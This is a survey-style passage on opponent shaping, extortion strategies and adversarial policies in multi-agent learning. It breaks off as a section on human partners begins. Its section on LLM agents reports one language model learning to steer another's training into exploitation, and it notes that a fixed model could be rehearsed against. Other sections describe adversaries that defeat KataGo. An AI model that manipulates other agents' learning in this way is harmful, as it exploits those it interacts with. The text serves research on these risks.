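Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a fixed policy can secure an unfair share of the gains in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one player, the extorter, cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other has cooperated and never after it has defected. If the other player cooperates in a share c of all rounds, the extorter cooperates in a share 5c/7, whatever the order of the other's moves. Under the payoffs used throughout,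 each player starts from the −2 of mutual defection, and cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. The long-run averages are therefore

extorter: −2 + 2c − 5c/7 = −2 + 9c/7

other player: −2 + 10c/7 − c = −2 + 3c/7

An extortion strategy makes cooperating the other player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. Here, the extorter gains three points over mutual defection for every point the other player gains. Both players' average payoffs rise as the other player cooperates more often, so the other player does best by always cooperating. It then gets about −1.57 a round and the extorter about −0.71, whereas each would get −1 if both always cooperated.

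The extorter chooses how greedy to be by setting e, the probability that it cooperates after the other player has cooperated. At e = 1 it plays tit-for-tat and the two players get equal payoffs. As e falls towards one half, the extorter's payoff rises towards −0.5 and the other player's falls towards −2. No fixed policy can get more than −0.5 from an opponent that best-responds. Such an opponent never accepts less than the −2 it can get by defecting, so the extorter has to cooperate at least half as often as the opponent does. But a greedier extorter also gives the other player less reason to cooperate. At e = 0.55, always cooperating earns the other player only 0.1 a round more than never cooperating, and a learner may take a long time to find out that cooperating is better.

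A player that refuses to be extorted can hurt the extorter more than itself. If it plays tit-for-tat, both players end up defecting forever and score −2 a round, which is 0.43 worse for the refuser and 1.29 worse for the extorter than if the refuser had given in. Refusing only loses points against an extorter that never changes, but it may teach an extorter that is also learning to share. Each round of mutual cooperation is worth 0.57 more to the refuser than giving in, so the refuser recovers its losses if fair play then lasts at least three quarters as long as the refusal did. Press and Dyson conclude that only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent can do better than give in, and that the game between two such players is an ultimatum game. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending players can bring about fairness and cooperation.

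People often give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played computer programs. More than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion did better than a generous policy when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Perhaps they saw no point in punishing a program that would not learn from it.

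### The opponent's learning as one long game

A policy that never changes does not take advantage of how slowly the opponent learns. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an agent, M-FOS, to exploit this as well. They define a larger game in which each move is choosing a complete policy for the next repeated game. The two agents play the repeated game, M-FOS receives its return, the opponent updates its policy, and M-FOS chooses again. This continues for 100 updates. The opponent's learning rule is part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a good sequence of policies without a formula for that rule. In the small games, however, M-FOS does see the opponent's current policy.

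Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each kind of opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. These are average payoffs per round:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

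The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than if it had always defected, which can't happen to an opponent that best-responds. The two payoffs imply that the learner cooperated about 95% of the time and M-FOS about 40%. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched between an extortionate policy and plain defection. Since the learner made one small adjustment after each game, it kept responding to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

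Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by training M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and computes a best response to it. With no lag to exploit, M-FOS learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71, about the same as the 5/7 extorter.

The LOLA result is more fragile. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS both with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and with a genetic algorithm, which varies many candidate policies at random and keeps the best, and they report the better result for each pairing. Only the version trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The other version ended up close to mutual cooperation with LOLA, at −1.03 and −1.02. The genetic algorithm version got only about −0.75 against the naive learner, so no single version of M-FOS achieved all the results in the table. Still, the LOLA result confirmed Foerster and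 colleagues' suspicion that a wider search could exploit LOLA.

Timing can matter as much as foresight. In a game of chicken where a crash scores −100, LOLA tends to go straight after its first update. M-FOS started with a random policy against a LOLA agent that had already committed to going straight, and it averaged −0.94 while LOLA averaged 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its opening policy, M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. Two LOLA agents, each trying to make the other swerve, averaged about −86.

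M-FOS uses one network to play and another to choose how to play. SHAPER, a later method by Akbir Khan and colleagues, merges them into a single recurrent network. Its memory carries over from one game to the next, so the network can detect how the opponent has changed.

### Crediting a move with what it teaches

Most practical learners update after a whole batch of games, which hides the effect of any one move. Suppose a naive learner plays 100 games in parallel and then updates once. A cooperative move in one game provides about 1% of the evidence for that update, but the update changes all 100 games that follow. A training method that credits the move only with later rewards in its own sequence of games counts all of the reward lost by cooperating but only about 1% of the benefit.

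In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) say that M-FOS's update gives too much weight to the current game, and they derive a rule, COALA-PG, that corrects this. It credits each move with its effect on the rest of its own game plus its effect on later games across the whole batch. They prove that the gradient is unbiased, and it needs neither second derivatives nor access to the opponent's parameters.

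In the prisoner's dilemma against naive learners, recurrent networks trained with COALA-PG cooperated early to draw the learner in, then exploited it towards the end. Networks trained with M-FOS's rule defected from the start and earned less.

### How two extorters come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues also suggest why selfish agents of this kind cooperate with each other. They first trained agents against naive learners, using exact returns, and the agents learned to extort them even when they started from constant defection. The researchers then trained two of these extorters against each other, and both became cooperative.

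The 5/7 policy helps show why. If neither player changes, two such extorters end up defecting forever, because each cooperates only 5/7 as often as the other. But each can raise its own payoff by cooperating more with the other. If both act on that incentive, the 5/7 in each policy can climb towards 1, where both play tit-for-tat and get −1 a round.

This process needs something to keep the agents retaliating, because if both also become forgiving after a defection, the reward for cooperating disappears. Cooperation was robust in groups that mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents. The naive learners gave each learning-aware agent a reason to reward cooperation and punish defection, while the other learning-aware agents made greed unprofitable. Groups of only learning-aware agents never got out of mutual defection, because no agent could watch another learn and so discover that its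 own play affects what others do later.

Two LOLA agents do worse with a long forecast of each other's learning than with a short one, because each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. This imagined learner starts from the real opponent's current policy. After one or a few imagined updates, it still resembles the other LOLA agent, and the two learn to cooperate. After 20, it has become an ordinary naive learner, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these extorting policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner gave in to the extortion.

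The same pattern appeared in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a polluted river. Either player can "zap" the other, freezing it temporarily. COALA-PG agents trained against naive learners got them to do most of the cleaning and to zap less. The naive learners still earned more than they did when paired with agents trained with other methods. COALA-PG agents that had also trained with one another divided the cleaning more evenly.

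### Adapting within a single game

These experiments still divide the agents into naive learners, which update often, and learning-aware agents, which update slowly and watch. Weis and colleagues removed the division by giving each agent both roles. Their agents are recurrent networks that see the whole record of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, so they can adapt during the game without changing their parameters. Training updates the parameters between games.

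Weis and colleagues had each agent play half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent, whose probabilities of cooperating in response to the previous round were chosen at random. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. One training method was standard independent reinforcement learning. The other trained a network to predict actions and rewards, used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favoured the actions with the best simulated results. With both methods, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other across ten random starts.

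Two altered versions of the experiment ended in mutual defection:

- Without the fixed opponents, each agent trained only against one other learner and had no need to identify anyone during play.
- With labels, the agent received a fixed opponent's exact policy at the start of the game, or a signal that it was facing another learner.

The second result is more surprising, because the agents did worse with better information about their opponents. Agents that know from the start who they face don't have to work it out from play, so they don't learn to adapt during a game, and an opponent has no adaptation to influence.

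Weis and colleagues tested that explanation in stages. They first trained an agent against fixed opponents only, and it learned to find a good reply to each within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion. On the payoff scale used here, the extorter got about −1.1 a round with the prediction-based method and about −0.75 with standard reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. With the prediction-based method, both moved to cooperating. With standard reinforcement learning, they started to cooperate, but some pairs later fell back into defection.

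The agents also cooperated selectively, mostly defecting against fixed opponents that did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does. Partway through training, they tried to extort each other early in a game, which led to more cooperation later on.

### When good adaptation is a weakness

The frozen agent in this experiment had done what much of opponent modelling aims for. It inferred its opponent's policy from a few rounds of play and moved to a good reply, and that was what made it open to extortion. Model regret can't detect the problem. A player that best-responds to the 5/7 extorter has a regret of zero, although it gets −1.57 a round. The table compares a perfect adapter with a player that always plays tit-for-tat:

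| Agent | Payoff if the opponent always plays the 5/7 policy | Payoff if the opponent finds its own most profitable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the policy and best-responds | −1.57 | Just above −2 |
| Plays tit-for-tat regardless | −2 | −1 |

An agent that adapts does better than a stubborn one against an extorter that can't change. When the opponent chooses its policy with the agent's responses in mind, the stubborn agent does better, because the opponent gains more by cooperating with it than by trying to extort it. The usual advice to keep improving the opponent model and the response to it therefore assumes that the opponent isn't choosing its behaviour to influence them.

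An agent can steer an opponent's beliefs as well as its policy. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) treats LOLA as one case of a more general method, in which the agent works out how its play changes some internal state of the opponent. LOLA uses the opponent's parameters as that state, while the paper's own method uses the opponent's belief, which is convenient when a known formula such as Bayes' rule governs how the belief changes. In the earlier example with a 90% type and a 40% type, the matcher starts by playing heads and switches to tails after seeing a single tails. An opponent that knows the matcher's types and starting belief can exploit this by playing tails, then heads, and win both rounds even though the matcher updates its belief correctly.

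One defence against being steered is to train with opponents that try to exploit the learner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network called DUOS to update an agent's policy after each match, using only the agent's own payoffs and record of play. They then repeatedly trained opponents to beat the current version and added them to its training. In matching pennies, this cut DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. It also reduced how much M-FOS and SHAPER could gain against it.

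### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested whether one language model, the shaper, can steer another's training through play alone. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, and each chose its action by producing a single token. Both prompts gave the rules and the last round's actions. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each outcome across five consecutive games of 20 rounds. The opponent updated after every game, while the shaper updated only after all five, to maximize its total reward. The researchers call this method ShapeLLM.

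In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Chicken pays 3 for going straight and 1 for swerving if only one player swerves. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt stag get 4 each and two who hunt hare get 1 each. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 3 for a hare. The payoffs below are per round, measured after training:

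| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The result in the first row goes well beyond extortion. An extorted player is better off cooperating, but this opponent kept cooperating with a shaper that nearly always defected, even though it could have earned at least 1 per round by defecting. The shaper reduced its cooperation quickly at first, held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The opponent may not have recovered because a learner that almost never defects gets little evidence of what defecting would earn. In matching pennies, the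 two outcomes in which the shaper wins became equally common. The opponent was therefore showing each side about half the time and losing nearly every round, like the fictitious player in the earlier example.

The extra information in the shaper's prompt does not explain its success. An ordinary learner given counts of the outcomes so far in the current game gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it averaged 2.60, but this apparent gain came from the models' initial leanings, which determined which player swerved. After the researchers changed the labels on the opponent's actions, the learner averaged 1.00 and the opponent 3.00. ShapeLLM scored close to 3 against the same relabelled opponent.

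In the last two rows, steering helped the opponent too. Ordinary learners ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs, while every run with a shaper reached the better outcome. In the final row, the researchers gave the shaper a preference for mutual cooperation. They had considered rewarding it with the sum of both players' payoffs instead, but then the shaper would have done best by cooperating whatever the opponent did, so the opponent would have done best by defecting. Whether the opponent gains therefore depends on the shaper's goals as well as its skill.

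The researchers also tuned the shaper's training settings separately for different games and opponents. Someone trying to exploit an unfamiliar model would have less opportunity to tune these settings.

### Cooperation without a controller, or manipulation

This work gives reason to hope that selfish agents can learn to cooperate without anyone directing them, but also reason to worry that more capable learners will take advantage of less capable ones. The same agent can do both. After 50 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS was cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in nearly 100% of rounds, and separately trained versions also learned to cooperate. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14%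 of rounds, so the way DUOS changed its policy over the matches was what led the learner to cooperate.

Lee and colleagues' tournament also shows that shapers can harm each other. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which give way, so they had effectively learned to treat every opponent as a naive learner. In chicken, both went straight and DUOS didn't yield to them, so the result was mostly crashes.

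The evidence for the hopeful reading is weaker outside two-player matrix games. In the Coin Game, DUOS behaved like an ordinary learner and showed no sign of steering other agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which five companies and three investors decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. Agents trained this way ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners and spent less on mitigation, with the same final climate risk. The researchers had first made mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise individual and collective interests hardly conflicted.

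Part of Advantage Alignment's success comes from a bias towards cooperation early in training. While agents are improving, they keep doing better than they expect, and the method favours helping others when that happens. But all the companies in the simulation shared one set of parameters, and so did all the investors. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents trained by separate owners. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment and LOQA out of their tournament because they could not reproduce the published results with their own implementations.

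Weis and colleagues' experiment comes closest to cooperation without a controller because each agent learned independently, but cooperation still depended on the mix of opponents, which the researchers chose. The prisoner's dilemma also makes reciprocity unusually easy, because each player sees every defection immediately and can punish it in the next round. Retaliation takes longer on the larger Coin Game grids.

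The evidence of manipulation is limited in a different way, because the manipulator could rehearse. M-FOS repeatedly replayed the first 100 updates of the same kind of learner, and Weis and colleagues' extorters trained against a frozen opponent. A rival company or a person can't be restarted like that, but a language model with fixed parameters can, because it adapts to what it reads within a conversation and, unless it has a separate memory, starts the next one afresh. Anyone with access to the model could practise on it as often as they liked. ShapeLLM exploited changes to a small model's parameters, so it did not test whether a model with fixed parameters can be manipulated this way.

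## Agents trained only against copies of themselves

Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Self-play needs no explicit opponent model, but it implicitly assumes that the other player plays the way the agent does. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, also makes this assumption when it searches, using its own policy network to predict its opponent's future moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this makes sense in training, where the opponent really is a copy. But KataGo searches the same way when it plays an unfamiliar opponent.

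### What self-play guarantees in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, this wrong assumption does no harm if self-play reaches an equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy has zero exploitability. Even if two separately trained agents reach different equilibria, neither gets a lower expected payoff when they play each other.

Some idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious play and double oracle, converge to equilibrium. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes double oracle, which keeps a list of policies for each player, solves the game restricted to those policies, and expands each list with that player's best response to the solution. It repeats this until there are no new policies to add, which in the worst case happens only after it has listed every policy in the game.

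In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through the three moves without becoming harder to exploit. If the copy plays rock, the agent learns paper. The next copy plays paper, so the agent learns scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but each has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. An equal mixture of three consecutive versions would have an exploitability of 0, but a developer who keeps only the newest version can't use that mixture.

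Deep reinforcement learning also departs from the ideal because a neural network improves by small steps, so it may stop at a policy that no similar policy can beat but a very different one can. The network also learns only about positions that arise in play against its copies. *ApproxED*, a 2023 paper on games with continuous actions, reports that earlier equilibrium-finding methods usually cycle or diverge. The proofs therefore don't cover the trained agent, which has to be tested.

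### Wrestlers and goalkeepers that win lying down

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many to calculate an agent's exploitability exactly. Researchers can still get a lower bound by freezing the agent and training an adversary against it.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots that play football penalties, wrestle, or try to run past a blocker. These victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, while the adversaries trained for only 20 million. The adversaries could observe a victim's actions but had no access to the inside of its network.

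In the blocking game, the adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either. To find out whether the adversary was winning through what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position:

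| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Doesn't see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

Seeing the opponent helps the runner against the kind of blocker it trained with and badly hurts it against the adversary. Extra information never lowers an ideal Bayesian agent's expected payoff, but the runner's network had learned responses that work only if the opponent behaves roughly like the blockers it trained with.

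The victims didn't lose just because their opponent's behaviour was unfamiliar. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in the blocking and wrestling games, although they won 30% to 50% of penalties. In wrestling, a player loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies, because it had fewer joints it could use to confuse the victim.

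Further training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in the blocking game to around 10%. But a runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to get past ordinary blockers, and new adversaries beat the retrained runners at least as often as before. The new adversaries won by tripping the runners.

### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

Those robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. KataGo, however, is far better at Go than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

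Wang and colleagues trained their adversary only on its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo. In its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to model KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game and learn little, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones and gradually allowed them more search.

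The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against premature passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits a move (roughly, the number of continuations it examines), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and the adversary won 97.3% of games against it. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware, the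 adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays so badly that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Such a cycle had seemed unlikely among strong Go players. Some researchers had argued that in real games, rankings become more consistent as skill rises. That may be true of players who are trying to play well, but it doesn't apply to one trained to exploit a particular opponent.

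The adversary's model of KataGo was also wrong, because it left out KataGo's search to run faster. A version that simulated the search exactly needed many times more compute and won no more often in tests with up to 128 visits, presumably because KataGo misjudged the ring with or without that much search, and the adversary only needed to predict that mistake.

People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs. Without retraining for new opponents, the adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela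 Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would hold against newly trained adversaries.

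For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary over nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small patches of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that working from small patches might be why KataGo misjudged large rings.

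| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first of these adversaries got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop it from taking a stone back. The others all used ring attacks, which differ in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find all the ring attacks about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network evidently learned about particular rings rather than rings in general.

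The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The adversary that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also takes relatively little computation. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program. In December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still used KataGo as an example of how adversarial play can defeat a strong agent.

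Since the transformer was vulnerable to the same attack, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only meets an opponent with its own strength and habits has little reason to explore strategies that neither uses. But they inferred this by elimination and didn't test a Go program trained in some other way. They allow that the weakness may come from deep learning more generally.

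### Partners who learned together

In cooperative games, self-play fails for a different reason. It may well find an equilibrium, even an excellent one, but such games often have many equilibria, and an agent trained to play one coordinates poorly with a partner trained to play another.

Lanctot and colleagues measured the damage with what they call joint-policy correlation. They trained several pairs of agents in the same way from different random starts, then swapped partners. If D is the average return of pairs that trained together and O is the average return of the swapped pairs, then

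proportional loss = (D − O) / D

In a game of laser tag, swapping partners reduced the players' combined return by 34% on the smallest of three maps and by 72% on the largest, where the agents saw less of what was going on. The agents in each pair were separate learners, not copies, but each had trained with only one other agent. Laser tag is also not fully cooperative. A player scores a point for tagging the other and loses none for being tagged, so neither player was trying to maximise the combined return. Swapping partners reduced returns by 2% or less in two other games, where agents collected apples or walked to separate destinations and could do so without coordinating.

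The effect is much larger in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint about the colour or number of the partner's cards, discards a card, or plays one. The team builds five stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points, and three misplays end the game. Hints are limited, so good teams give them extra meanings.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents separately with a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where separately trained agents play together. One agent would hint at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner would take the hint as an instruction to play the second.

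Part of that gap came from differences in the agents' network designs. One published self-play agent, which the researchers had picked for its good cross-play, averaged 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random starts. But designers of real agents can't count on having chosen the same network design.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of the first nine levers scores 1, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its own copy. But nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so a separately trained agent will probably have settled on a different one, and the expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. Two agents that both take this into account pull the tenth lever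 and score 0.9.

In Other-Play training, the designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. The agent then maximises its average return with a partner that follows the same policy under a random relabelling. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so the two players see them shuffled differently in each training game. An agent cannot use "blue" as a code for "discard", because its partner may see those cards as red.

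| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the card-prediction task, the agent also learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable or safe to discard, which encourages it to rely on facts about the cards. Adding this task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play did. The agents trained with both methods also did better with human partners than a self-play agent.

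Other-Play removes only codes that depend on the labels. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code still works however the colours are shuffled, but it is just as confusing to a partner who hasn't learned it. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning attacks the codes themselves. As Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Off-Belief Learning*, a hint that a card is green carries one fact that holds whoever gave it, and possibly others that depend on the partner's habits. To keep only the first kind, the agent assumes that all moves so far came from a fixed policy π₀, such as choosing at random, and that everyone will play the new policy π₁ from now on. It values an action a by

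Q(a) = Σ P(hidden cards | what the agent has seen, π₀) × (return from a, with everyone playing π₁ afterwards)

where the sum runs over all the possible hidden cards. A random player's hints reveal nothing about its intentions, so the agent relies only on the facts in them. It still gives useful hints itself, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on those facts.

The assumption about the past is deliberately false, but it helps because every agent trained this way makes the same one. Hu and colleagues prove that π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices determine exactly one π₁. The beliefs about hidden cards are fixed in advance, and the value of each action depends only on what happens later, so one can work out the policy backwards from the end of the game. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy.

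A small game shows how this differs from level-k reasoning. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and earn the team 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns the team 0.5 points.

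- Self-play agents use the lamp as a code. With their training partner they earn 10, but about half of the separately trained pairs have opposite codes and lose 10, so cross-play averages about 0.
- A level-1 Alice, who best-responds to a random Bob, expects Bob to waste anything she shows him. She ends the game for 1 point.
- With off-belief learning, Alice pays to show Bob the pet, and the team earns 5 with any partner trained in the same way.

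In Hanabi, agents that treated past moves as random scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so agents can earn most of the points without a shared code. Researchers can repeat the method, using the resulting policy as the new π₀. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner has been sharing useful facts and infers a little more from each hint. By level 4, agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, compared with 24.14 and 21.77 for Other-Play agents with the same network design. When paired with an agent that Hu and colleagues had trained to favour colour hints, the level-4 agents scored 21.78 and the Other-Play agents 4.05.

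The method needs a simulator that can restart play from imagined hidden cards, and its guarantee holds only in games where players take turns. The agent also does not adapt to its partner during a game.

A high cross-play score also shows only that an agent plays well with others trained by the same method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether small programming differences between developers would break even this compatibility. They varied the details of Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game, and discarded the half of the 22 versions that played poorly with themselves. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one method in one game and assumes that the developers have agreed on the method.

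### Training with a varied population

The obvious remedy is to train with many different opponents or partners. Lanctot and colleagues did this by extending double oracle. Their method uses reinforcement learning to train each new policy against a mixture of the policies already on the list, with every listed policy keeping at least a small share. In laser tag, this cut the loss from swapping partners from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. The added generality lowered the scores of pairs that had trained together, slightly on those maps and from 109 to 90 in the walking game, where swapping partners had hardly mattered.

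In zero-sum games, the evidence that training against a population of opponents helps is mixed. In Leduc hold'em, Lanctot and colleagues' agents won more from weak opponents than agents trained by a neural version of fictitious play, but ended up more exploitable. The agents that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained against many older versions of their opponents, and KataGo had trained against nine rounds of adversaries, but both remained vulnerable. The opponents lacked variety in both cases, as the older robots all stood up and ran, and the KataGo adversaries all built rings. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest using broader population methods for Go, but neither team tested them.

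The lever game shows why varied training partners are hard to get in cooperative games. A thousand partners trained by self-play will be spread over the nine levers with a reward of 1, and none will pull the tenth. An agent trained with all of them gets an average reward of about 0.11 from any of the nine and nothing from the tenth, so it never learns the one choice that strangers could agree on. Adding more partners of the same kind doesn't help. Before developing Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi, and it didn't produce good cross-play.

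Newer tests support the same conclusion. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which each player sees only part of the relevant information. The table gives scores for two of the six kitchens. In the second, partners have to settle on a convention while they play. Fictitious Co-Play is a population method.

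| Method | First kitchen, self-play | First kitchen, cross-play | Second kitchen, self-play | Second kitchen, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 194 | −30 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 175 | −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 | 1 | 95 | 23 |
| Coding agent (Claude Fable 5.1) | 200 | 196 | 231 | 218 |

Fictitious Co-Play has a small gap between its two scores in the first kitchen mainly because it hardly learned to cook.

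The coding agents in the last row are language models that write a policy as a computer program, test it and revise it. Chirra and colleagues told them to write programs that play well with independently written partners, but the agents could test each program only with a copy of itself. Practising against copies evidently does not by itself prevent good play with other partners. Reinforcement learning does not favour one high-scoring convention over another, whereas a language model can try to choose the one an unfamiliar partner would expect.

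Two runs of the same language model share habits, which may explain some of the agreement. But programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a set of conventions that human players use. The agents played better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions, but they scored lower than the best of those methods when paired with themselves and with one another.

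## Modelling human partners and rivals

Developers can agree on a training method for their agents, but they cannot retrain the people those agents will work with. People are slower than trained agents, make mistakes and change their habits as they learn. An agent therefore starts with a wrong opponent model if it assumes that its human partner plays perfectly or plays the way the agent does.

The effect of that error depends on whether the person is a rival or a partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for its rival's best reply and expects to earn 3, but it earns 7 because the rival makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent makes a move that would earn both players 8 if its partner replied well, but the partner makes a mistake and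 they get 1, the worst result in the game.

### Cooking with people in Overcooked

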